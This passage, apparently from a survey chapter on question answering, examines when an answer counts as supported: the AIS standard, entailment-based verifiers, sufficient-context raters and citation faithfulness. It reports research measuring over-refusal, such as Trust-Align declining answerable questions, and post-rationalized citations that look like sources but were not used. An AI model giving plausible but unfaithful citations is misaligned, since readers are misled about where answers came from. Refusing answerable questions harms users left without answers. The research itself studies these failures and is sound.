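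### Attributable to Identified Sources

A pattern with one gap is enough for a short answer, but language models write whole sentences and paragraphs, often as part of a conversation. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, proposed a standard for such text, which they named Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS). The system has to supply a statement *s* along with *P*, one or more parts of some collection of texts. The statement meets the standard if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence

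"According to P, s",

where the hearer interprets *s* relative to a particular time.

A hearer who had read only the passage about von Neumann would not affirm "According to this passage, John von Neumann developed the CPU", so the answer fails. The phrase "according to" leaves open whether the passage is true. The reference to a time accounts for statements about "the president", whose truth depends on the date. Such statements caused trouble at TREC when documents from 1987 named Ronald Reagan.

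AIS also requires that the statement be understandable without guessing. A reader cannot interpret a reply such as "He wrote it in 1945" without knowing who "he" is and what "it" refers to. Human annotators therefore first judge whether they can interpret the statement, using the earlier conversation, and then judge whether the text supports it. NLI distinguishes between a text that contradicts a statement and one that neither supports nor contradicts it, but under AIS the statement fails in both cases.

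Researchers have since applied a similar rule to long documents with tables and images. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CiteVQA*, wrote 1,897 questions about 711 PDF documents, with the help of an automatic pipeline. A model has to answer each question and mark the region of the page that supports its answer, and it gets credit only if both are right. Ma and colleagues argue that this matters most in fields such as law, finance and medicine, where people need to trace a conclusion to its source. They tested 20 models, including these three:

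| Model | Score for answers alone | Score for answer and region together |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro-Preview | 86.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5 |

The models' answers score almost equally well, but the models differ greatly in how often a user could confirm an answer by looking at the marked region. Subtracting the second column from the first doesn't give the exact share of correct answers with a wrong citation, because the first column averages grades from 0 to 5, rescaled to 100, and the second counts only answers that pass both tests. Some of the low scores may also come from models that read the right table but gave poor coordinates for it. That would be a less worrying fault in the model, but it would be just as unhelpful to a user sent to the wrong part of a 40-page document.

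### From question and answer to premise and hypothesis

Chen and colleagues automated the entailment test. Their design resembles the one Kouylekov and colleagues had planned in 2006, with separate components to prepare the premise, write the hypothesis and compare the two. Chen and colleagues thought the idea was worth trying again because models for rewriting text and for NLI had improved greatly. Their procedure has four steps, shown here with the question "Who developed the central processing unit (cpu)?"

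1. *Find an answer.* A QA model selects a stretch of text from the passage. It is a version of BERT, a language model from Google, that Chen and colleagues trained on Natural Questions. For this question it selects "John von Neumann", which matches the gold answer.
2. *Write the hypothesis.* T5-3B, a Google model with about three billion parameters, joins the question and the answer into a statement: "John von Neumann developed the central processing unit (cpu)." Chen and colleagues had trained it for this task on 86,000 pairs of question and answer, mostly from SQuAD.
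3. *Write the premise.* Another copy of T5-3B takes the sentence that contains the answer and rewrites it so that it makes sense outside its passage. Its training set had about 11,000 examples. The sentence reports that the mathematician John von Neumann distributed a paper about the EDVAC, an early computer, on June 30, 1945. It has no pronoun or shortened name to replace, so it can serve as the premise as it stands.
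4. *Compare them.* An NLI model based on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, estimates the probability that the premise entails the hypothesis. The premise connects von Neumann with a paper about a computer, but does not mention a CPU or say that he developed one. The model finds no entailment, and the verifier rejects the answer.

The rewriting in step 3 changes more in an example from Chen and colleagues' slides. The question asks for the revolution period of Venus, the time it takes to orbit the Sun, in Earth days. The passage says that Venus orbits the Sun every 224.7 Earth days, and then, "It has the longest rotation period (243 days)". If the QA model answers "243 days", step 3 replaces "It" with "Venus" so that the premise given to the NLI model names the planet. That premise gives the time Venus takes to turn on its axis, so the verifier rejects the answer. If the QA model answers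 "224.7 days" instead, the premise is the sentence about the orbit, and the verifier accepts the answer.

The passage gives both numbers as periods of Venus in days, and "revolution" and "rotation" are easy to confuse, so a model that relies on matching words could well choose the wrong number. The hypothesis keeps the whole question, so the NLI model has to check the word "revolution" as well as the name of the planet. This is the main advantage over a check that only looks for the answer in the text.

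Steps 2 and 3 can also introduce errors. The slides report error rates below 5% for writing the hypothesis and below 10% for rewriting the sentence. In one failure, the question is how old the vice president of the United States is, and the QA model answers "Mike Pence". The converter produces "Mike Pence is the vice president of the United States", which a text could entail without giving anyone's age. In another, the question is who wrote *The Art of War*, and the QA model correctly answers Sun Tzu. The sentence attributes "the work" to Sun Tzu, but the rewriting model fails to replace "the work" with the title, so the NLI model rejects an answer that the passage supports.

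### Training labels that contradict the criterion

Chen and colleagues started from an NLI model trained on Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference (MNLI), a large general-purpose collection of premises and hypotheses. To adapt the verifier to QA, they made about 191,000 more training pairs from Natural Questions, called NQ-NLI. They ran the QA model on each training question, then wrote a hypothesis and a premise from its answer as in steps 2 and 3. They labelled the pair as entailed if the answer was correct and as not entailed if it was wrong. The slides describe the wrong answers as other high-ranking predictions of the QA model, but correctness still determines the label.

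They trained their best verifier on these pairs and an equal number from MNLI. NQ-NLI has only two labels, so they merged MNLI's "neutral" and "contradiction" into "not entailed".

The labels in NQ-NLI conflict with the purpose of the verifier. If the CPU question had been in the training set, its pair would have been labeled "entailed", even though Chen and colleagues say that the premise does not entail the hypothesis. The opposite error is also possible, since a pair is labeled "not entailed" when its passage supports an acceptable answer that is missing from the list of gold answers.

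In 2006, Harabagiu and Hickl had similarly trained their entailment program on 2,500 correct answers as positive examples and 2,500 incorrect answers as negative ones. The labels in SPARTE are closer to the entailment criterion, because they record whether the document entails the hypothesis.

The harm from the labels depends on how many correct answers in NQ-NLI have an inadequate premise, which Chen and colleagues did not count. If there are few, the verifier may still learn the general pattern from the rest. The MNLI pairs should also help, since people labelled those for entailment itself. The trained verifier also rejected the correct answer about the CPU, so it had not learned to accept every correct answer.

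The number of unsupported answers the verifier accepted is unknown. Chen and colleagues studied 300 cases by hand, but chose them from those where the verifier disagreed with the gold answers. A correct answer that lacked support but was accepted would have counted as a success and been left out of the sample. To estimate how many there were, someone would have to sample the answers the verifier accepted and read the passages.

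### A test on unanswerable questions

The test on SQuAD 2.0 avoids the problem with the training labels, because Chen and colleagues used a verifier trained only on MNLI and no QA data. It classified 90.2% of held-out MNLI examples correctly.

The QA model proposed an answer even to questions that the paragraph cannot answer. According to the slides, Chen and colleagues had trained it for this test on the first version of SQuAD, where every question has an answer, so it never abstained. The verifier rejected 78.5% of the model's answers to these unanswerable questions. Chen and colleagues gave the verifier the gold answers to the answerable questions, and it accepted 82.5% of them.

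According to the paragraph in one example, Dyrrachium, an important naval base on the Adriatic, fell again to the Byzantines. The question is which naval base fell to the Normans, and the QA model answers "Dyrrachium". The sentence does not mention the Normans, and the verifier rejects the answer. When the question is where Dyrrachium was, the verifier accepts "Adriatic".

If a user asked 100 questions, half of them unanswerable, and the QA model found the gold answer whenever there was one, then at these rates the verifier would accept about 41 of the 50 good answers and 11 of the 50 bad ones. About one in five of the answers that reached the user would be bad, compared with one in two without the verifier, and the user would lose about nine good answers. This was a strong result for a model with no QA training, but the verifier makes too many errors to guarantee that the answers it accepts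 are good.

The test is also little evidence of how well a verifier detects answers that are right for the wrong reason, because SQuAD 2.0 has few of them. When a paragraph doesn't answer the question, any answer the QA model proposes counts as wrong, so a verifier that rejects it is catching a wrong answer. Rejecting a true answer because its passage is inadequate takes the same skill of noticing missing information, but the passage may be more misleading. For example, the sentence about von Neumann contains the right name and comes from material about early computers.

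### What each step contributes

Chen and colleagues tested how much steps 2 and 3 helped by leaving them out. They used the verifier trained only on MNLI, ranked the QA model's answers by the probability of entailment, and calculated F1 for the top-ranked answers. They replaced the hypothesis from step 2 with the original question followed by the answer, and the rewritten sentence from step 3 with the original sentence. Both changes lowered the scores on all the datasets.

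This is expected of a model trained on MNLI, because MNLI's hypotheses are statements and a question followed by a name is not one. A sentence that begins with "It" or "The work" may also lack the name that the NLI model has to match.

They also tried using the full passage as the premise, which worked better than the rewritten sentence on two datasets, Natural Questions and BioASQ (biomedical questions). The sentence that contains the answer does not always contain the rest of the evidence. In one example, the question is who sang "It Must Have Been Love". The answer, Roxette, is in a sentence that describes the group as a Swedish pop duo, but the song appears only later in the passage. Step 3 can replace a pronoun with a name, but it does not add facts from later sentences, so the verifier rejects an answer that the passage as a whole supports.

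Using the full passage as the premise also has disadvantages. Chen and colleagues trained a verifier on NQ-NLI and MNLI without step 3, so that it learned from full passages instead of rewritten sentences. When they combined each verifier's score with the QA model's own confidence, the full-passage verifier did much worse. Most of the difference came from SQuAD 2.0 and from the dataset with Jia and Liang's misleading sentences, where the question and the passage often differ in one small detail. Such a detail is probably easier to notice in a short premise, while a long passage has more sentences that can seem to match the hypothesis.

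The choice of premise therefore determines whether the verifier tests if a single sentence or the whole passage is sufficient to entail the answer. If a system shows its users the whole passage, they can check the answer against all of it, which favours using the passage as the premise and makes rejecting Roxette a mistake. Chen and colleagues suggest a rewriting model that also reads the question and gathers everything relevant to it from the passage, which would keep the premise short without losing the evidence.

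### How much a reader may add

A natural objection to the entailment rule is that no text contains everything needed to understand it. Readers add what they already know, and are usually right to. A verifier that allowed no outside knowledge would reject almost every answer. Even the Kuwait example depends on it, because the hypothesis calls Kuwait a country and the text about the ship does not.

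Supporters of the rule can reply that their sense of entailment already allows for ordinary knowledge, unlike entailment in logic, where the conclusion must follow from the premises alone. Harabagiu and Hickl describe the standard in the entailment competitions as what a person could "reasonably" infer from the text. The people who labelled MNLI also relied on their own sense of what follows, and Chen and colleagues call the resulting criterion somewhat coarse. AIS refers to a generic hearer, who brings the common knowledge of an ordinary speaker to the text, and its "chosen level of confidence" allows inferences that are less than certain.

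The reply works for knowledge that nearly everyone has, such as that Kuwait is a country. It does not extend to knowing that Michael is the villain of *The Good Place*, which a user would need the passage to confirm. Many cases are less clear. In another example of a right answer for the wrong reason from the slides, the question is when the mobile game *Clash Royale* came out in the United States, and the text gives its global release date as March 2, 2016. Chen and colleagues want further evidence that "globally" includes the United States. Most readers would probably take this for granted, and a generic hearer might well affirm the statement. But games sometimes reach particular countries before or after their general release, so asking for more evidence is not absurd.

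Readers also differ in how much knowledge they can add. A doctor can see that a medical abstract supports an answer when a patient cannot, and a fan of *The Good Place* can fill in what a passage leaves out about its villain. AIS avoids this variation by fixing one standard reader, which makes judgements easier to compare but may be too strict for a tool that only specialists use.

Current evaluations still set different standards for support. In *AttriSwarm* (2026), a language model judges whether the cited parts of a document support an answer. Its instructions forbid outside knowledge and add that "Missing context is not support." The judge splits the answer into claims and rates support as full only if the evidence backs all of them. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) gave human annotators much more lenient instructions. Evidence passed if it supported at least one fact in the answer, and annotators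 were to decide borderline cases in favour of support. Evidence that backed only one of an answer's two facts would pass under these instructions, but the judge in *AttriSwarm* would call the support partial. *MultAttnAttrib* acknowledges that its rate of support is best read as an upper limit on how often the evidence is fully sufficient. Rates of supported answers from different studies are therefore comparable only if the studies allow readers to fill in the same kinds of missing information.

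A system can often avoid the dispute by showing more text, such as a sentence that identifies Michael as the villain. When the verifier rejects an answer, the system can search for better evidence before deciding whether to withhold the answer. The user then loses a true answer only when the search fails, which should happen less often for well-documented facts than for obscure ones.

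## The view that a correct answer counts even without full support

Some researchers would let a system give an answer that is probably true even when a further search finds no passage that settles the question. People ask questions to get true answers, and language models have learned many facts that the retrieved passages leave out. A system that rejects every unsupported answer can't give users these facts. On this view, support is one sign of correctness among several, and a system should weigh it alongside the model's confidence.

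A small experiment illustrates the loss. Fasolino (2026), in *In RAG We Trust?*, gave 37 questions about well-known subjects to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and told it to answer only from the retrieved passages. It was right in 77.6% of runs, compared with 83.7% when it answered from memory without passages. The two conditions used different instructions, so the six-point difference is only a rough measure of the loss. From memory, the model correctly named the San Francisco 49ers as Kaepernick's team, but with the passages it replied "Not enough information". When all the passages were true but irrelevant, it declined to answer in all 147 runs.

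*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studied in detail cases where a model answers correctly without full support from the passages. It holds that an ideal model would answer correctly when the passages and its own knowledge together are enough, and would otherwise abstain or ask for more information.

### Sufficient context and entailment

Let Q be a question and C its context, the text the model receives with it. Joren and colleagues call C sufficient if some answer A′ is plausible for Q given the information in C. "Plausible" means that A′ is the right kind of answer, such as a place for a question about where someone was born. C must also contain everything needed for a definite answer, so it is insufficient if its information is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory.

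Entailment holds when the context C establishes that a particular answer A answers the question Q. Sufficiency requires only that C establish some answer to Q, so a rater can judge it before the model has answered and without a gold answer.

The passage about Venus, for example, has enough information to answer the question about the planet's revolution period, but it doesn't entail the wrong answer, "243 days". A sufficiency check would accept the passage whichever number the model gave, so it can't replace a check of the answer itself.

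The definition allows some outside knowledge. "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient context for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Joren and colleagues count the context as sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. A reader has to know that no train runs from Texas to France, so sufficiency depends on the same judgement about common knowledge as entailment does.

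### How well a program can judge sufficiency

Joren and colleagues had people label whether the context was sufficient in 115 pairs of question and context from four public datasets, including Natural Questions, without using gold answers or model responses. The pairs were deliberately difficult, and the context often mentioned someone or something from the question without answering the question. The table shows how well five automatic raters reproduced the labels. Precision is the share of contexts rated sufficient that really were, and recall is the share of sufficient contexts that the rater found.

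| Rater | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Needs the gold answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example | 0.930 | 0.935 | 0.935 | No |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, instructions only | 0.870 | 0.885 | 0.871 | No |
| FLAMe, a 24-billion-parameter rating model | 0.878 | 0.853 | 0.935 | No |
| TRUE-NLI, an entailment model | 0.826 | 0.938 | 0.726 | Yes |
| Search for the gold answer in the context | 0.809 | 0.870 | 0.758 | Yes |

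The scores for TRUE-NLI are consistent with it missing 17 of 62 sufficient contexts and wrongly accepting 3 insufficient ones. Joren and colleagues expected more misses than false acceptances, because a context that entails the gold answer must be sufficient, but a sufficient context need not entail the gold answer. For example, the context may describe one person while the gold answer concerns another with the same name.

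The comparison does not fairly test how well an entailment model detects support. TRUE-NLI processed the context in separate chunks and kept the highest probability, so it could not combine facts from different chunks. But Joren and colleagues chose its threshold to give the best F1 on the same 115 pairs, which inflates its score.

Sufficiency judgements can also be unstable. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025) reports that a model gave opposite verdicts in two runs on a text saying that Metallica earned $43.1 million from their 2004 tour. In one run it labelled the text sufficient, and in the other it labelled it insufficient because the figure might cover more than the tour. A yes-or-no label also hides differences of degree. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) describes a newer benchmark with five levels of evidence, including partial support that still lets a reader infer the answer.

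### Correct answers from insufficient context

Joren and colleagues used the best Gemini rater to sort questions by whether their context was sufficient. They took 452 questions from FreshQA, whose answers change over time, and 500 each from MuSiQue and HotpotQA. The context was sufficient for 77.4% of the FreshQA questions but only 44.6% of those from MuSiQue. Four models, all released between May and August 2024, answered the questions. The table gives the percentage each model answered correctly, first for questions with sufficient context and then for those with insufficient context.

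| Model | FreshQA | MuSiQue | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.1 / 44.1 | 83.4 / 61.4 | 71.9 / 59.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 89.1 / 41.2 | 83.4 / 49.5 | 67.5 / 49.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 73.1 / 33.3 | 74.0 / 40.4 | 66.7 / 38.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 27.5 / 6.9 | 23.3 / 10.1 | 64.1 / 37.9 |

Joren and colleagues summarise the models' accuracy with insufficient context as 35–62%. This range roughly fits the three larger models, but Gemma did much worse on two of the datasets. Abstentions count as failures in these percentages, so the models' accuracy on the questions they answered was higher.

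The same models did far worse on the insufficient contexts in the human-labelled set. GPT-4o was right on 23.1% of them, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemma on 9.6% each. Those questions were harder and depended more on context, which probably explains much of the difference. Mistakes by the automatic rater explain less. On the labelled set, about 4 of the 53 contexts it called insufficient were sufficient, so it would have to be much less accurate on the other datasets for its mistakes to produce rates of 40% or 60%.

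Joren and colleagues read through the correct answers and sorted them into eight types.

| Type | How the model can be right | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no question | A guess is right half the time | Is there a total eclipse in the United States this year? |
| Limited choice | A guess has a fair chance | Which of two bands has more members? |
| Multi-hop, fragment | It infers a missing link | The context says that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but not that *Mickey's Safari in Letterland* belongs to the Mickey Mouse series |
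| Multi-hop, partial | It supplies a missing fact | The context lists the actresses in a film, but not the television role the question asks about |
| Too many hops | It carries out complex reasoning | The model must compare lists of winners of three cycling races, year by year |
| Ambiguous question | It guesses the intended meaning | Who is the spouse of a cast member of a certain film? |
| Rater error | The sufficiency or correctness label is wrong | None given |
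| Known without context | It learned the answer in training | None given |

The answer has valid grounds in some of these types but not in others. A guess about the eclipse has none, but a model that combines a list of actresses with a fact it knows has good grounds, some of which lie outside the text. In the cycling example, the context seems to contain all the facts, and the hard part is combining them. The 35–62% therefore doesn't measure how often answers are right for the wrong reason.

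Joren and colleagues did not count the cases of each type, though they think answers known from training explain most of the total. They also report that many correct answers remain after they remove the questions a model gets right without any context. This check can miss things the model knows. On FreshQA, Gemini 1.5 Pro abstained on every question when it had no context, so the check would remove nothing even if the model had learned many of the answers.

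### Combining sufficiency with self-rated confidence

A system that abstained whenever the context was insufficient would lose all these correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was correct. They obtained this self-rated confidence in two ways:

- *P(True)*, for open models: sample 20 answers to the question, ask the model five times whether an answer is correct, and turn the replies into a probability.
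- *P(Correct)*, for commercial models, where so many calls would cost too much: ask for the two likeliest answers with a probability for each, and keep the likelier one.

They then fitted a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning several signals into a probability. If c is the confidence and s is 1 for sufficient context and 0 otherwise, it has the form

P(wrong answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁c + b₂s)),

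where the three values of b come from the data. The system abstains if this probability is too high. In practice, this amounts to using two cut-offs for confidence. If both b₁ and b₂ are negative, the cut-off is lower by b₂/b₁ when the context is sufficient. A system might, say, answer at a confidence of 0.6 with sufficient context but require 0.85 without it. A confident answer can still get through without support.

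The method raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10% for Gemini, GPT and Gemma, compared with using confidence alone. On HotpotQA, the gain was over 10% for Gemma when it answered only its safest questions, and over 5% for Gemini at about 70% coverage. For Gemma on MuSiQue, b₂ was zero, so the label added nothing. Joren and colleagues suggest that confidence alone was enough to predict most of Gemma's errors there because it got only 18.4% of the questions right.

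Training a model to abstain worked less well. Joren and colleagues trained Mistral 7B on MuSiQue examples. In a fifth of these, all with insufficient context, they replaced the answer with "I don't know". After training, the model's abstentions fell from 11.8% to 2.2% of questions, and its correct answers fell from 28.8% to 23.0%. More recent training does produce abstention. In *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) tested Trust-Align 3B, which abstained on 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from. But Trust-Align attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions, and refused many that other models answered correctly.

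Self-rated confidence is useful for choosing which answers to give only if right answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, distinguish this property from calibration, which means that answers given, for example, 75% confidence are right about 75% of the time. Suppose a system gives four answers, three of them right, and assigns 75% to each. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help in choosing among them. If it assigned 20% to the right answers and 10% to the wrong one, it would be badly calibrated, but its confidence would separate them perfectly.

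Current models are only moderately good at judging whether they have enough evidence to answer. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, asked models to make this judgment before answering, and measured confidence both by the percentage the model stated and by the probability it gave to choosing "answer" over "seek more information". A score of 0.5 means that confidence ranks successes above failures no better than chance, and 1 means that it always ranks successes higher. On MuSiQue, stated confidence scored 0.724 for Kimi K2.6 and 0.682 for Qwen3.8-27B, while the probability scored 0.750 and 0.738 respectively.

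Li and colleagues also take the emphasis on correctness further than Joren and colleagues. They define how sufficient evidence is by how often a given model answers correctly from it, so the same evidence can be sufficient for one model and insufficient for another. This is a sensible basis for deciding whether to answer or keep searching, but it does not distinguish knowledge from luck. A model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question would be right half the time, so its evidence would count as 50% sufficient even if it had none.

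### What a strict rule would cost

The share of unsupported answers that are correct indicates how far to trust an answer without support. This can be very different from the share of correct answers that are unsupported, which indicates how many correct answers a system would lose by withholding everything unsupported.

The table compares them, using the retail study, GPT-4o's results from Joren and colleagues, and *PageRecall* (2026), a small study of questions about research papers. In the two GPT-4o rows, "unsupported" means the context was insufficient. The counts in those rows are calculated from the published percentages, and the first column there includes abstentions.

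| Questions | Unsupported answers that were correct | Correct answers that were unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated retail records | 148 of 5,598 (2.6%) | 148 of 7,205 (2.1%) |
| FreshQA, GPT-4o | 45 of 102 (44%) | 45 of 357 (13%) |
| MuSiQue, GPT-4o | 170 of 277 (61%) | 170 of 356 (48%) |
| Research papers, multiple choice | 15 of 16 (94%) | 15 of 37 (41%) |
| Research papers, free-form | 5 of 12 (42%) | 5 of 13 (38%) |

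On FreshQA, GPT-4o was right on 44% of the questions with insufficient context, but a strict rule would have rejected only 13% of its correct answers, because most contexts were sufficient. On the multiple-choice questions in *PageRecall*, a strict rule lowered accuracy from 90.2% to 53.7%. The scoring gave a blank no more credit than a wrong answer, so withholding an answer could never raise the score.

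In real use, a wrong answer usually does more harm than a blank. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a blank 0, and a wrong answer −w. If a share p of unsupported answers is correct, showing them is worthwhile on average when

p − (1 − p)w > 0, or w < p / (1 − p).

For the multiple-choice questions this limit is 15, so showing unsupported answers is worthwhile unless a wrong answer does more than 15 times as much harm as a right one does good. On the contexts that people labelled insufficient for Joren and colleagues, GPT-4o gave 12 right answers and 8 wrong ones, so the limit is 1.5. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 5 right answers and 21 wrong ones, so its limit is about 0.24. For the retail questions the limit is 0.027, so almost any concern about errors justifies withholding unsupported answers. The calculation treats support as having no value of its own, which supporters of the entailment rule would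 dispute.

### Whether memory explains the difference

Models cannot have memorised invented records, which is the obvious explanation for the low retail figures. Other results suggest that memory matters a great deal but does not fully explain the figures.

Thakur and colleagues tested 27 models on features added to the video game Minecraft after March 2025. They wrote 300 questions from wiki pages created after that date and measured how well models answered them without retrieval. Average scores for each family of models ranged from 7.6% to 19.8%. GPT-OSS 120B had the highest, though its training data predates all the pages. Thakur and colleagues attribute its correct answers to guesses from older rules of the game. For example, a player who knows that iron tools accept a certain enchantment might guess that the new copper tools do too. The researchers still want the model to abstain in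 these cases, but someone who cares mainly about correct answers might reasonably accept such a guess.

So models can be right fairly often about facts they have never seen, if those facts follow a familiar pattern. The retail answers seldom follow one. Of the 16,800 answers that Choi and colleagues collected, 4,650 respond to questions that ask for a number, and others respond to questions that ask for dates, names or sets of items. Few people or models would guess a total revenue of $20,712.52. Joren and colleagues' study includes yes-or-no questions and choices between two options, which are much easier to guess.

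Public information isn't always well known either. *Evidence Sufficiency and Model Comparisons in MexRegQA* (2026) tested ten models on Mexican regulations. The models answered 16–36% of the questions correctly from memory and 97–100% when given the relevant text. A company building a system for such a field can expect fewer correct answers from memory than results on Wikipedia questions suggest.

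The studies also measured different things. Joren and colleagues rated whether a fixed context was enough to answer the question, while the retail judge checked whether evidence the system had found for itself supported its claims. A retail system that reported the right revenue had almost certainly found it in the records. The best test would use the same system and judge on matched questions about public and invented facts. Tao and colleagues came close by using invented names in MuSiQue, which made the models' answers depend much more on the text. Memory probably explains much of the difference between the retail study and the others, and the difficulty of guessing the retail answers probably explains a good part of the rest.

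### When accuracy hides the difference

Suppose a system produces four answers, A to D. A and D are correct and supported, B is correct but unsupported, and C is wrong and unsupported. The QA model's confidence scores and an entailment verifier's scores rank them differently.

| Answer | Correct | Supported | Rank by QA confidence | Rank by entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | 2 | 1 |
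| B | Yes | No | 1 | 3 |
| C | No | No | 3 | 4 |
| D | Yes | Yes | 4 | 2 |

At 50% coverage, the system gives the two highest-ranked answers. Ranking by confidence selects B and A, and ranking by entailment selects A and D. All three answers are correct, so the two methods have equal accuracy, but B is not supported and A and D are.

At 75% coverage, accuracy does differ, because the confidence ranking adds the wrong answer C and falls to 67%, while the entailment ranking adds B and stays at 100%. This difference comes from C being wrong, not from any lack of support. The order B, A, D, C would match the accuracy of the entailment ranking at every level of coverage, even though it puts an unsupported answer first, so any measure that uses only correctness would score the two rankings the same.

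Someone who values support has to measure it directly. *SURE-RAG* (2026) counts every unsupported answer as unsafe, even if it is true. Under that rule, the risk at 50% coverage would be 50% for the confidence ranking and 0% for the entailment ranking. *From Relevant Memories to Sufficient Evidence* (2026), which tests systems that answer from past conversations, instead reports the share of answers that are both correct and fully supported. Its own system reached 73.2%, and two others reached 55.4% and 58.9%.

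### What the user can check

Supporters of the entailment rule reply that a lucky or remembered answer gives the user nothing to check. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) treats "correct but unsupported" answers as failures for this reason. In its example, a system correctly names Shakespeare as the author of *Romeo and Juliet*, but the document it retrieved mentions only *Hamlet*.

The missing support matters little for *Romeo and Juliet*, since anyone can easily look up the author. It matters more for obscure or recent facts, which are harder to look up and which models are less likely to have learned. One of the Minecraft questions is how many armor points copper horse armor gives, and the correct answer is 4. Without retrieval, Llama 3.3 70B answered 8. Qwen3 32B had passages about other kinds of horse armor, and answered that the copper kind was not a recognised item and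 would give 0. Both answers sound as confident as a correct one would, so a user can't tell from the wording that they are wrong.

A compromise is to give the answer but say that the passages do not confirm it. The user then benefits from the model's knowledge and knows to check the answer. This still requires a way to detect missing support, so even a designer who cares mainly about correct answers needs a verifier or a sufficiency rater.

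Another option is to keep searching. *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's Agentic RAG* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2026) describes a Google system that does this. When its rater finds the context insufficient, the system states what is missing and searches for it. The system answered 90.1% of questions correctly on a multi-hop test where it also had to choose among four document collections. Rashtchian and Juan, who also worked on *Sufficient Context*, present the system's answers as traceable to their sources, which is much of what the entailment side wants.

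More searching can also lead a model to answer questions it should decline. In the Minecraft study, models declined to answer 17.1% of the unanswerable questions without retrieval and 56.4% after one search. Allowing up to two more searches lowered that share to 46.4% and raised accuracy on answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a new creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered using a passage about Magma Cubes.

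## The view that the model must have used the evidence it shows

Some researchers count an answer as right for the wrong reason if the model found the passage it cites only after settling on the answer, even if the passage entails that answer. The model presents the passage as its source, but it relied on something else, usually its memory.

Entailment verifiers and AIS only compare the passage with the statement, so they cannot detect whether the model used the passage to reach its answer. To find out, an investigator has to change what the model reads or examine its internal workings.

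### Faithful and plausible explanations

This view draws on research into explaining the decisions of language-processing systems. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two properties of an explanation. It is faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning behind the model's decision, and plausible if it convinces people. In their example, a judge sees a program's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but the program relied on other factors, the judge may accept a prediction they would have rejected had they known the real reasons.

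A citation is an explanation in this sense if the reader takes it to show where the answer came from. A reader who finds that the cited passage fits the answer has judged only plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge faithfulness by inspection, because anyone who could would already understand the model and need no explanation.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users who trusted the answers with sensible-looking highlights would make better decisions, although they would learn nothing from the highlights about how the system chose its answers. Citations could work the same way. If a model finds a fitting passage more often when its remembered answer is right, users who trust its cited answers will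 do well even if the model never uses the passages to answer.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to measure faithfulness by degree, because every explanation simplifies the model's reasoning and a critic can always find some input where the two differ. They would rather know whether an explanation method is faithful enough for a particular task or kind of input.

### Three conditions for a faithful citation

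Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, apply the distinction to citations. A model's citation of a document for a statement is faithful if it meets three conditions:

1. The document is one of those the model retrieved.
2. The document supports the statement.
3. The document causally influenced the statement.

Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked "What is the capital of Germany?" and has two documents, one stating that the capital is Berlin and the other that Berlin has the best nightlife. If the model takes the answer from the first document and cites it, the citation is faithful. But the model may already have the answer in memory and search for a document that matches it, which they call post-rationalization. If it then cites the first document, the citation is correct but unfaithful, and the output is identical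 to the faithful one. If it searches only for the word "Berlin", it may cite the document about nightlife, which does not support the answer.

The output alone cannot show whether the model used the document it cites, so Wallat and colleagues propose two tests that a faithful citation should pass. First, if someone alters the relevant information in the cited document, the model should either change its statement or arrive at it in another way. Second, if someone adds irrelevant documents and the answer doesn't change, the citation shouldn't change either.

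### Planting a phrase in another document

Wallat and colleagues based an experiment on the second test. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that the company Cohere had trained to answer from documents and cite them. The experiment had three steps:

1. Give the model a question from Natural Questions with five passages from Wikipedia, and record its answer and citations.
2. Take a phrase for which the model gave a citation, usually only a few words such as "Emperor penguin", and append it to a different document.
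3. Ask the question again, and check whether the model now cites the altered document for that phrase.

A bare phrase tells the model nothing about the question, so a model that cites what it used should ignore it.

| Document that received the phrase | Questions | How often the model cited it |
|---|---|---|
| A random document | 1,344 | 12% |
| A relevant document that the model had not cited | 702 | 57% |
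| A document that the model had cited for something else | 829 | 55% |

The model did not always repeat the phrase in its new answer. Wallat and colleagues could match it in 63–70% of cases. The 12% for random documents is 116 of the 936 matched cases, and those 116 are about 9% of all 1,344 questions.

Wallat and colleagues conclude that post-rationalization is common, and describe up to 57% of citations as post-rationalized. Their experiment shows that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a source. But every case behind the 57% contained a planted phrase, so the figure doesn't measure how often ordinary citations are unfaithful.

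The results also don't show where the answers came from. The experiment had no condition without documents, so it is unclear how many answers the model already knew. The model may instead have read the answer in one document and then chosen a citation by matching words. This is quite possible with Command R+, which first writes an answer without citations and then a version with them. The citation would still be unfaithful, but the answer would not have come from memory.

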